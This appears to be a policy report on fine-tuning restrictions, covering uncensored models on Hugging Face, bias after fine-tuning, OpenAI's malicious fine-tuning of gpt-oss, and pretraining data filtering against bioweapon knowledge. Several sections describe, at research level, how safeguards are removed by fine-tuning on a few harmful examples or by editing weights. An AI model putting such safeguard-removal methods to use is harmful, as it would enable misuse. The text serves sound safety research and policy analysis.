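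Among people who might alter a model themselves, tamper resistance is most likely to stop curious users. Removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but it became much easier in the months before May 2026, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Even so, many people would give up at the first technical problem.

A criminal group can spread the cost of removing a model's safeguards over many customers, so an hour of extra training is trivial. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier investigation of 212 malicious AI services, which criminals used for tasks such as writing phishing emails and code to exploit software flaws. The investigators identified eight language models behind the services, and some operators had chosen models without safeguards. A safeguard that cost tens of thousands of dollars to remove might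 deter such groups, but no current defence seems to come close to that.

Tamper resistance can't be expected to constrain states. A state that can pretrain a capable model has an option that Tamirisa and colleagues assume attackers lack. Keeping a model's weights secret could deny a state something it can't easily replace, at least for a while, but adding a safeguard to downloadable weights could not.

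### What people can already download

Ready-made models without refusals are easy to find on Hugging Face by searching for the usual tags. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 in July 2026, a tiny part of the over 2.9 million models that the site hosted that month, according to AI Forensics. The count misses any models that their uploaders did not label, but it probably includes many versions of the same few originals.

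Some are altered versions of very capable recent models. One uploader says its version of a leading Chinese model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it, which might deter a few but doesn't prevent misuse.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards without help. He saw this as different from letting a site distribute the altered models to everyone, and suggested that people raise the matter with Hugging Face.

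Hugging Face's content policy bans some things outright, including sexual material involving minors and content that breaks the law. It also bans models designed for hacking, but a model's purpose is hard to prove. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to a rule quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. This rule seems a more natural basis for acting against models without refusals, since an uploader who has deliberately removed a model's refusals would struggle to show that they had minimised either risk. The policy also lets Hugging Face moderate other content case by case as machine learning advances, though ConductAtlas notes that it sets no criteria for doing so.

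The penalties include removing a model, disabling access to it, and closing the uploader's account. Enforcement relies at least partly on complaints. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a model has to choose a reason and describe the problem, which opens a public discussion. The company says it prefers to settle conflicts collaboratively. That may work well for a disagreement about a faulty dataset, but it seems poorly suited to dealing with someone who is distributing a hacking tool.

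Outside complaints sometimes lead to action. While reporting *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, journalists from Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models that appeared to break its rules. The company removed some but not all of them.

The October takedown that Stokel-Walker describes shows how hard it is to judge models by their purpose. Some of the uploader's models that stayed up were labeled "unrestricted", and such a model may be just as useful to a hacker as one advertised for hacking. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* takes a similar approach to sexual deepfakes and extremist propaganda, judging each project in context, including how its makers configure and market it. Uploaders can easily evade rules like these by changing the description. The rules can still make harmful models harder to find, because someone with little skill is more likely to search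 for an advertised hacking model than to work out which general model would work.

Checking what models actually do would be better but would take much more work. A hosting site would have to run every model on a set of harmful requests, and to find out how a model might behave after further training, it would have to do that training too. Casper and colleagues say that hosting sites struggle to identify models that break their rules, and that researchers don't yet have a good way to evaluate thousands of models at once.

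### Does delay still help?

Tamper resistance may still deter some curious users who act alone, because it adds delay and cost. A person who has to spend a week learning how to alter a model may lose interest, or make a mistake that attracts attention. Tamper resistance is less likely to deter people who can use work that others have shared.

Suppose a much better defence raised the cost of removing a model's safeguards a hundredfold, from $50 to $5,000 (both figures are invented). Very few curious users would pay that. But if one enthusiast did and uploaded the result, everyone else could download it without paying any of the $5,000.

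The same problem limits what delay can achieve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a company that keeps its weights private can hope to deny adversaries its newest abilities for roughly that long. Software makers could use that time to fix flaws the model finds, for instance. A defence that an expert can remove in an afternoon delays adversaries by only an afternoon. One that took several months of expert work to remove would delay them about as long as withholding the weights, while letting honest users have the model immediately. Nothing in the outside tests suggests that current defences are close to this.

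Tamper resistance and hosting rules might work better together. With strong tamper resistance, fewer people could produce an altered copy of a new model, and an effective hosting rule would limit how many people each copy reached. If only a few groups could alter the model, a hosting site would have a few files to look for instead of thousands.

Even then, the site would need other sites to cooperate. In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models depicting real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai users organised to save the models by moving them to Hugging Face.

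## Do restrictions reduce bias, or get in the way of reducing it?

Tamper-resistant training and the tests that companies run after fine-tuning mostly protect a model's refusals. People use the word "bias" for at least four harms, and protecting refusals helps more against some of them than others.

| Harm | Example | Can a refusal prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful output on request | A user asks for abuse aimed at an ethnic group | Yes, if the model recognises the request |
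| Stereotypes in ordinary answers | Asked for a story about a surgeon and a nurse, a model always makes the surgeon a man | Rarely, because the request is innocent |
| Unequal decisions about people | A model shortlists fewer qualified women than equally qualified men | Only if the model declines to make such decisions about anyone |
| Poor service to some groups | A model misunderstands questions written in a dialect | No, since a refusal would be worse service still |

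A chatbot may refuse an employer who tells it to reject all women, but it will give a list to one who asks for the ten best applicants, and no one can tell from that request whether the list is unfair. A restriction could reduce the last three harms only if it preserved how a model treats people in ordinary use or required someone to measure it.

### Toxic replies after ordinary fine-tuning

The best evidence that restrictions could help concerns hateful output. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, tested six small open-weight models from Google, Meta and Microsoft. They fine-tuned the chat version of each with LoRA on Dolly, one of the harmless datasets that Qi and colleagues used. They gave the models 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity, and had another AI model flag hateful replies. The table shows the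 share it flagged.

| Model | Before the developer's chat training | Chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

In three of the four models with a public base version, one pass of fine-tuning on Dolly undid most or all of the reduction in toxicity from the developer's training. Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base version. Llama-2 was the only model that didn't become more toxic, and its chat version was the most toxic to begin with.

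Hawkins and colleagues also tested prompts about race, gender, age and religion. For Phi-3-mini, toxic replies rose from 1% to 9% on race and from 5% to 15% on gender. But Llama-2's toxic replies on gender fell from 15% to 12%, after Meta's own training had apparently raised them from 7%. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it much more toxic. Hawkins and colleagues tested popular models that users had fine-tuned and shared on Hugging Face. A version of Llama-2 without refusals gave toxic replies 10% of the time, compared with 6.3% for the original, while a similar version of Gemma-2-2B gave them 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6%. Many of the prompts were fragments of text to continue, and a model can avoid toxicity by continuing an offensive fragment politely instead of refusing.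 A company that tested only refusals could therefore miss a rise in toxicity, or block a model that wasn't toxic.

All six models are small and at least two years old. Hawkins and colleagues also didn't establish why toxicity rose.

### When the model learns bias from its new data

Some training data contains the bias. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on popular novels, mostly bestsellers, making a separate version for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They then asked each version to complete sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". They avoided asking openly about social groups because that might have made the models' answers more cautious.

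The models' answers varied with the decade of the novels used to train them. Women appeared in leadership roles in 8% of the relevant answers after training on novels from the 1950s, and in 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. Same-sex relationships rose from 0% with novels from the 1980s to 10% with novels from the 2000s. Negative portrayals of Islam rose from 26% to 38% with novels from the 2000s, which Madhusudan and colleagues think probably reflects attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They attribute these differences mainly to the books, not to the models' design or earlier training.

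Each model completed each sentence only 50 times, so the smaller shifts are uncertain. A model that imitates the 1950s can be useful for writing a historical novel, but it becomes a problem when it is used to describe job applicants. None of the sentences gave the models anything to refuse, so a restriction that preserved their refusals perfectly would have changed very little.

A developer that screened training data for hate would probably let most bestsellers through. It would also miss data unrelated to social groups, such as the insecure code that made Domingues and colleagues' models give more discriminatory answers.

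### Using fine-tuning to reduce bias

Fine-tuning on better data can reduce bias. Researchers often test this with collections of stereotypes such as StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet gives a model a choice between a stereotyped answer, one that goes against the stereotype and one that makes no sense. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention. Kazi (2024), in *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and BERT, an older language model, on examples from both collections and reported gains of up to 20%. The models became good at avoiding racial stereotypes but still had trouble avoiding gender stereotypes. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made three small models more resistant to bias in all seven categories tested, with the largest gains for age,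 profession and ability.

Fine-tuning can also help people whose English differs from the English in most tests. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) added mistakes that non-native speakers often make, such as wrong prepositions, to standard tests of bias. In one test, the model has to work out whether "him" refers to a carpenter or a housekeeper. Llama-3.1-8B was right 29 percentage points more often when the correct answer matched the gender stereotype. When errors affected 20% of the words, the difference grew to 32 points for Llama and from 7 to 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B. The models seemed to rely more on the stereotype when the sentence was harder to interpret.

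Marcuzzi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a different set of reasoning questions containing similar errors. They excluded questions with gendered words so that the training wouldn't teach the model the answers to the bias tests. After this training, errors no longer made the model more biased in one test, and their effect shrank in the carpenter test. Training on correct versions of the same questions did not have this effect, so the improvement came from the exposure to errors. They tried this on only one model, and it reduced only the bias that errors added, not the bias the model already had.

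Another approach is to change whose opinions the model learns from. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers, mostly on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

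The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune seven models, making separate versions from each group's feedback. They also tried different ways of combining ratings when people disagreed. In the table, a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Women's feedback instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' feedback instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
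| White participants' feedback instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Keeping every rating, compared with no fine-tuning | Toxicity 0.242 lower |
| Using the majority's rating, compared with no fine-tuning | Toxicity 0.158 lower |
| Using only unanimous ratings, compared with no fine-tuning | Toxicity 0.039 lower |

Fine-tuning on people's feedback made a much bigger difference than which group gave it. How the researchers handled disagreement also mattered more than whether the feedback came from women or men. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that is lost in a majority vote. They may be right, but keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from. People disagreed about 85% of the answers, so requiring unanimity would have discarded most of the data.

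The third row isn't evidence that Black participants gave worse feedback. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models, and its ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to the White participants' views. Ali and colleagues found that its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whose views the experts shared. Their study also measured the tone of answers, not whether any of the models would make fairer decisions.

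### A better score and a fairer decision

Some bias tests measure abilities that have little to do with fairness. In one experiment in *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-3.5 to pick out the stereotype among several answers. It did so more often after fine-tuning, which they counted as an improvement. Recognising stereotypes might help a model avoid them, but a model that recognises stereotypes about working mothers could still rate these women lower as job candidates.

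A model can also do well on a test by becoming biased in the other direction. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, gave models questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. For each question they calculated

gap = |p(stereotyped answer) − p(opposite answer)|

where the two probabilities add up to 1, so that an even-handed model scores 0. Google's Gemma-2 gave the stereotyped answers an average probability of 0.81. When the researchers used a standard method to make it unlearn them, the probability fell to zero. A test that counted only stereotyped answers would have called this a complete success, but the model now gave the opposite answer every time, and its gap had risen from 0.61 to 1.

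Arzaghi and colleagues got much better results by adding a penalty for any difference between the two probabilities. They minimised

loss = −λ₁ · L_unlearn + λ₂ · L_learn + λ₃ · L_gap + λ₄ · L_norm

The first term makes stereotyped answers less likely, and the second makes the opposite answers more likely. The third, the new penalty, pulls the two together. The fourth keeps the model close to its original behaviour on neutral prompts. The λ's set each term's weight.

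To see whether this led to fairer decisions, they fine-tuned both the original and debiased models to make predictions about people from written descriptions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. In the last three rows, the gap is the difference between the share of men and the share of women who received the positive prediction.

| What the researchers measured | Original model | Debiased model |
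|---|---|---|
| Stereotype gap | 0.560 | 0.059 |
| Gender gap in employment predictions | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| Gender gap in predictions of high income | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Gender gap in credit predictions | 0.050 | 0.118 |

In Llama, the debiasing removed 89% of the stereotype gap but only 12% of the employment gap and 2% of the income gap. The credit gap more than doubled, although the credit dataset was small and its results varied a lot. Llama's results were the least encouraging of the three models. Across all three, 23 of 27 fairness measures improved, and Arzaghi and colleagues found the overall improvement statistically significant. So the debiasing helped, but the stereotype score didn't predict how much it would help with a particular decision.

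Part of the difficulty is that the models learned from real records in which outcomes for men and women differed. A model that predicts those records accurately will reproduce much of the difference, even if it starts with few stereotypes.

People may also use a model differently from how researchers test it. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African-American Vernacular English, each paired with a Standard American English version with the same intent. They asked models to rate the tweets from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the African-American versions more negatively, and the difference grew when a prompt included both versions. Naming the dialects increased the difference further.

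Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the score the standard version had received. This reduced the average difference between the two versions' scores when the models rated tweets one at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, bias fell on about five of the 12 traits, though the paper gives two different lists of which ones. The improvement did not reliably carry over when the models compared tweets side by side, which is closer to what an employer does when drawing up a shortlist. A developer that tested the model one applicant at a time might therefore approve it without detecting the larger bias in side-by-side comparisons.

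### Whether the base model's bias carries over

The original developer's fairness training matters most if a fine-tuned model inherits most of its bias from the original. If the bias comes mainly from the new data, the person doing the fine-tuning has more control over it.

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on more than 400,000 online biographies to predict people's occupations, after removing pronouns such as "she" and "his". For each occupation they calculated

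ratio = share of women's biographies classified correctly / share of men's biographies classified correctly

using the original pronouns to tell the groups apart. The model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". An employer that searched for surgeons with this model would overlook more of the women.

Debiasing RoBERTa before fine-tuning hardly changed these ratios. More surprisingly, replacing its weights with random numbers, so that it began with no knowledge of language, hardly changed them either. The pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same (a correlation of 0.93). The fine-tuning data was the best predictor of the ratios. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher.

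Steed and colleagues tried training on equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and it barely reduced bias. They think the model picks up bias from how people write about men and women as well as from how often they do. They advise developers to pay more attention to the quality of their data and to check for harm in the setting where people will use the model.

An earlier paper, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), reported more encouraging results for debiasing a model first. When models were fine-tuned to reduce bias on one task, then fine-tuned on others without further debiasing, some of the benefit could last. Arzaghi and colleagues' results, with newer models, fall between the two.

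None of this applies to someone who adapts a model without training it. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four chat models sentences about two people with different jobs and asked which of them a pronoun referred to. The pattern of gender bias across 40 occupations was nearly the same whether or not the researchers gave the models instructions and worked examples (a correlation of at least 0.94), but the strength of the bias could change. With instructions, the average bias of the largest model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 22% to 10%, though it still leaned the same way on the same jobs.

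Instructions that asked for fairness had mixed effects. The best method for Llama 3 8B reduced its average bias from about 27% to 6%, but the pattern of bias stayed strong in the other three models. Two methods that had Llama reconsider its answers made it slightly more biased.

A plausible way to reconcile these findings is that training on hundreds of thousands of biographies can override what a model learned earlier, while a few lines of instructions leave its weights unchanged. This explanation has not been established, because the studies also used different models and measures.

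### A hiring model under three rules

In this hypothetical example, a company uses a language model to shortlist applicants for management jobs. The applicants include 200 qualified men, 200 qualified women and many unqualified people. The table uses invented numbers to show what might happen under three rules.

| | No fine-tuning allowed | Fine-tuning allowed | Fine-tuning allowed with a fairness test |
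|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men shortlisted | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| Qualified women shortlisted | 100 (50%) | 120 (60%) | 136 (68%) |
| Gap | 10 points | 20 points | 2 points |
| Qualified people shortlisted | 220 | 280 | 276 |

Without fine-tuning, the model lacks information about what the company's managers do, so it overlooks many good applicants of both sexes. It also keeps its existing bias. The company can write better instructions, but Sivakumar and colleagues' results suggest that it can't rely on them. If many applicants aren't native speakers, the company also can't use Marcuzzi and colleagues' approach of training the model to handle their English.

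If the company can fine-tune freely, it will probably train the model on its past hiring decisions. The model becomes much better at spotting the kind of person it hires. But if its managers have favoured men, the model learns that too, and the gap between men and women doubles. More women make the shortlist than under a ban, which helps them if the company interviews everyone on it. If it has only 100 interview slots, the extra men will take some of the women's places.

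Under the third rule, a test reveals the 20-point gap, and the company has to fix it before using the model. In the table the fix succeeds, but the model finds four fewer qualified people. In practice the fix might fail, as Steed and colleagues' attempt to balance the data did, and the company might then have to fall back on the original model or on human recruiters. Even then, the test would have prevented the most unequal outcome.

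The test also has to be good enough to find the problem. The uncertainty in a measured gap is roughly

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of men and women shortlisted, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of each in the test. With 200 qualified people in each group, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points. A measured gap of 2 points would be consistent with a true gap anywhere from 11 points in the men's favour to 7 points in the women's. The company could get a more precise answer from the same number of applications by changing only the names and pronouns in each one and seeing whether the model changed its mind.

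Changing "Emily" to "James" would miss other kinds of bias, such as bias against applicants who write in a dialect or make mistakes with prepositions. If the company compares applicants side by side, the test should do so too. The tests that hosting companies already run are unlikely to catch any of this. Microsoft's check for "hate and unfairness", for example, screens for harmful content, which an all-male shortlist of qualified applicants does not contain. Discrimination law may also give the employer reasons to look further.

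### Protecting the developer's work or the customer's

People who favour restrictions can argue that the developer's fairness training is worth keeping, since few customers have the money or skill to reproduce it. Customers who accidentally undo the developer's training lose a great deal. In the four models for which Hawkins and colleagues could measure the effect, that training had reduced toxic replies by between a third and nine-tenths.

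Developers had made less progress on gender stereotypes, so further fine-tuning had less to undo. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The average bias fell from 41% to 34% for Mistral 7B, and from 31% to 29% for Falcon 40B. Kondapally and colleagues found dialect bias in three models, even though all three had been trained to be harmless. If a model's developer has done little to reduce a particular bias, preventing other people from changing the model mostly preserves that bias.

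The opposing argument is that restrictions take away fine-tuning, the main tool of the people who know the local harm. An employer, for instance, may know which phrases its managers use about women they don't want to promote, while the model's original developer probably doesn't. Fine-tuning is also one of the main ways to improve a model for people it serves badly. Many of the popular modified models that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face were for languages other than English. A German version of Llama-3.1-8B was no more toxic than the original overall (4.0% compared with 4.1%), while a Chinese version was perhaps slightly more so (5.5%).

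But being able to fine-tune a model doesn't mean that people will use fine-tuning to make it fairer. None of the community models that Hawkins and colleagues tested came with published safety results. Most customers fine-tune a model to do a job better, and may never check how it treats different groups. Those who try to debias a model can make things worse, as the Gemma experiment shows.

Restrictions on fine-tuning can reduce some kinds of bias and get in the way of reducing others, which may be one reason the experts in Uuk and colleagues' survey were divided over bias. The case for restricting careless fine-tuning is strongest for toxic output, because developers have made the most progress there and fine-tuning on ordinary data can undo it. The case is weakest for poor service to particular groups, because the developer may not have noticed the problem. For unequal decisions, a ban on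 fine-tuning preserves the original model's bias, while unrestricted fine-tuning may add the customer's own. A testing requirement could reduce both if the test measures decisions and the customer can act on the result.

None of these studies measured how a restriction affects bias. They compare models before and after training, or with and without debiasing, but a restriction also changes what people do. An employer that can't fine-tune a hosted model might train an open-weight one with no checks, or go back to human recruiters, who may be more or less biased than the model. To measure the effect of a restriction, researchers would have to follow similar organisations under different rules and compare their decisions about people. OpenAI's withdrawal of its fine-tuning service could give them a chance to do this, if enough of its former customers agreed to share their records.

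## Do restrictions limit help with biological and chemical weapons?

Unlike an unfair hiring shortlist, a chemical attack or an epidemic cannot be undone. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that frontier AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. The experts whom Uuk and colleagues surveyed rated fine-tuning restrictions higher for weapons than for any other risk. That confidence is justified only if models give people real help with these weapons and the restrictions still block that help when people try to get around them.

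### Knowing and being willing

A model helps a would-be attacker only if it knows something useful and is willing to say it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, turned this into a measure:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related expert knowledge that a model answers correctly. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them.

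One study tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. Accuracy on biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models usually complied with less than 5% of harmful requests, while those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. One method of removing the safeguards was fine-tuning on just 51 harmful examples.

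The table shows the measure calculated for the smallest and largest models, with assumed compliance rates of 5% before and 95% after. The actual rates varied by model.

| | 1 billion weights | 405 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| With safeguards (accuracy × 0.05) | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| Without safeguards (accuracy × 0.95) | 0.523 | 0.808 |
| Safety gap | 0.495 | 0.765 |

With safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally harmless. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would see little sign that the larger model was more dangerous. Dombrowski and colleagues found the same widening gap in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. They found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

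The measure probably understates how much the gap grows with model size, because guessing gets about 25% of the questions right. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing scores zero, the small model falls to 0.40 and the large one to 0.80, and the gap doubles instead of growing by about half. Even the rescaled score may overstate what the small model knows, since another group found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right.

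Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model answers harmful requests as well as harmless ones. If it answers harmful ones less well, the measure exaggerates the danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. The measure also leaves out the harm fine-tuning does to a model's other abilities. Fine-tuned models did 10 to 30 percentage points worse on ordinary trivia questions, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Editing the weights directly, without any training, did not have this effect, so a restriction that stopped only fine-tuning would leave an adversary with the better of the two methods.

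Careless users can also unintentionally make it easier for others to get help with weapons. If the clinic's note-taking model loses its refusals, the doctors who use it are unlikely to ask it about weapons. But if the clinic publishes the model to help other clinics, anyone can ask, including an adversary who would otherwise have had to remove the refusals.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

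Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it with malicious fine-tuning. Its researchers played the role of an adversary with expertise in machine learning, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. Such an adversary could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. For biology, they trained it further on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles like those used in competitions. They never released the altered models.

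OpenAI compared the results with a standard from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged that its closed model o3 fell below this level, so it used o3 for comparison, in a version that did not refuse requests. It also tested three leading open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

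| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to call |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
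| Average of four tests by SecureBio, an outside group | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

The test of long answers shows why both halves of the Safety Gap measure matter. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the altered version scored above the human experts, who got about 20%. The altered version scored below the experts' 54% on finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, even after training aimed at that weakness.

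According to OpenAI, most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. Teaching the model more biology, the expensive part of the attack, seems to have achieved relatively little. This is mildly reassuring about adversaries with large budgets but less so about everyone else, because removing refusals costs little and a browser is easy to supply.

The cybersecurity results were weaker still. Training raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the measurement uncertainty, and every version of gpt-oss matched or fell below o3. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing helped in only 4% of attempts. The model mostly failed at ordinary things, such as managing its time and using its tools.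 OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker probably couldn't make that many attempts on a live network unnoticed, though someone searching for flaws on their own machine could.

### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for considering the release acceptable. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High capability in either area. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, so releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download.

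The claim that the model is below High concerns absolute risk and would hold even if no other model existed, while the comparison with other models concerns marginal risk, the extra danger from one more release. OpenAI had not altered the other open-weight models in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much danger gpt-oss added. This also meant nobody had established how dangerous the existing models could become.

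OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR counted eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones. It considered the sixth urgent recommendation, to set clear criteria for deciding when a model has High capability, only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores but cannot tell how close they came to changing the decision.

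The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 working days and did not ask METR whether to release the model. The review also excluded adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had imagined. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the result. Even if the start-up meant no harm, its model could be more dangerous than anything OpenAI tested.

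### What has changed since August 2025

OpenAI's argument about absolute risk is much harder to make for today's best open-weight models. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year, and Mozilla's more recent figure was about four months. On any of these estimates, people can probably now download models about as capable as ChatGPT Agent was then. But these estimates are of general ability, and the lag in biology could be different.

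The argument about marginal risk, by contrast, is weak because it gets easier to make with every release. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the best existing one on some test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the best open-weight model scores 30 points higher. OpenAI warned of this in the study and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. It also expected that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

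Closed models can add to the problem even when their safeguards hold. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open model on a closed model's harmless answers can raise the open model's harmful capability.

Refusals are so easy to remove from an open-weight model that its knowledge largely determines how much it can help an attacker. A developer that wants to publish a capable model safely therefore has to make its answers about these weapons less accurate, as well as train it to refuse.

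### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested the most direct way to limit help with biological weapons by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, leaving out text related to biological threats.

The filter had two stages. A simple program first searched the documents for terms on a list of words associated with the unwanted subject, and more than 90% passed without further checks. A small AI model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, was then used to select which of the remaining documents to remove. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught, which was about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the material used in the last phase.

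The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. On a demanding test of biological-threat knowledge, they did no better than chance. This test did not show the models a list of answers, so they could not guess by comparing the choices, and the result is stronger evidence that they lacked the knowledge than a low score on the usual test.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it. They compared filtering with circuit breakers, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the safeguards added later.

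The difference was just as clear when the models were fine-tuned on harmless encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. So even if fine-tuning on the clinic's records removed every refusal from a filtered model, the model would not gain knowledge about biological weapons that wasn't already in it or in the records.

The 10,000-step attack was small by the standards of a determined adversary. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $150 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. The experiment shows that filtering survives an attack of that size, but not how it would fare against the adversary in OpenAI's study, who could spend thousands of times as much.

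### When someone supplies the missing facts

Models trained on data with facts about biological threats filtered out can still use those facts when a prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats with the help of an AI model and gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models then performed well.

Circuit breakers did better than filtering when the prompt contained the material, because they interfered with the model's ability to use it. Combining the two protected against a range of attacks better than either did alone. But no combination withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text that had been filtered out.

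How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds less. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing when the work involves finding, comparing and applying many papers, which a capable model can do much faster than a novice.

For a closed model, the same weakness could be useful. A company could filter information about dangerous biology out of the model and keep it in a separate database that only approved researchers could connect to the model. Those researchers would get the help they need, while anyone else who tricked the model into answering would get very little of that information.

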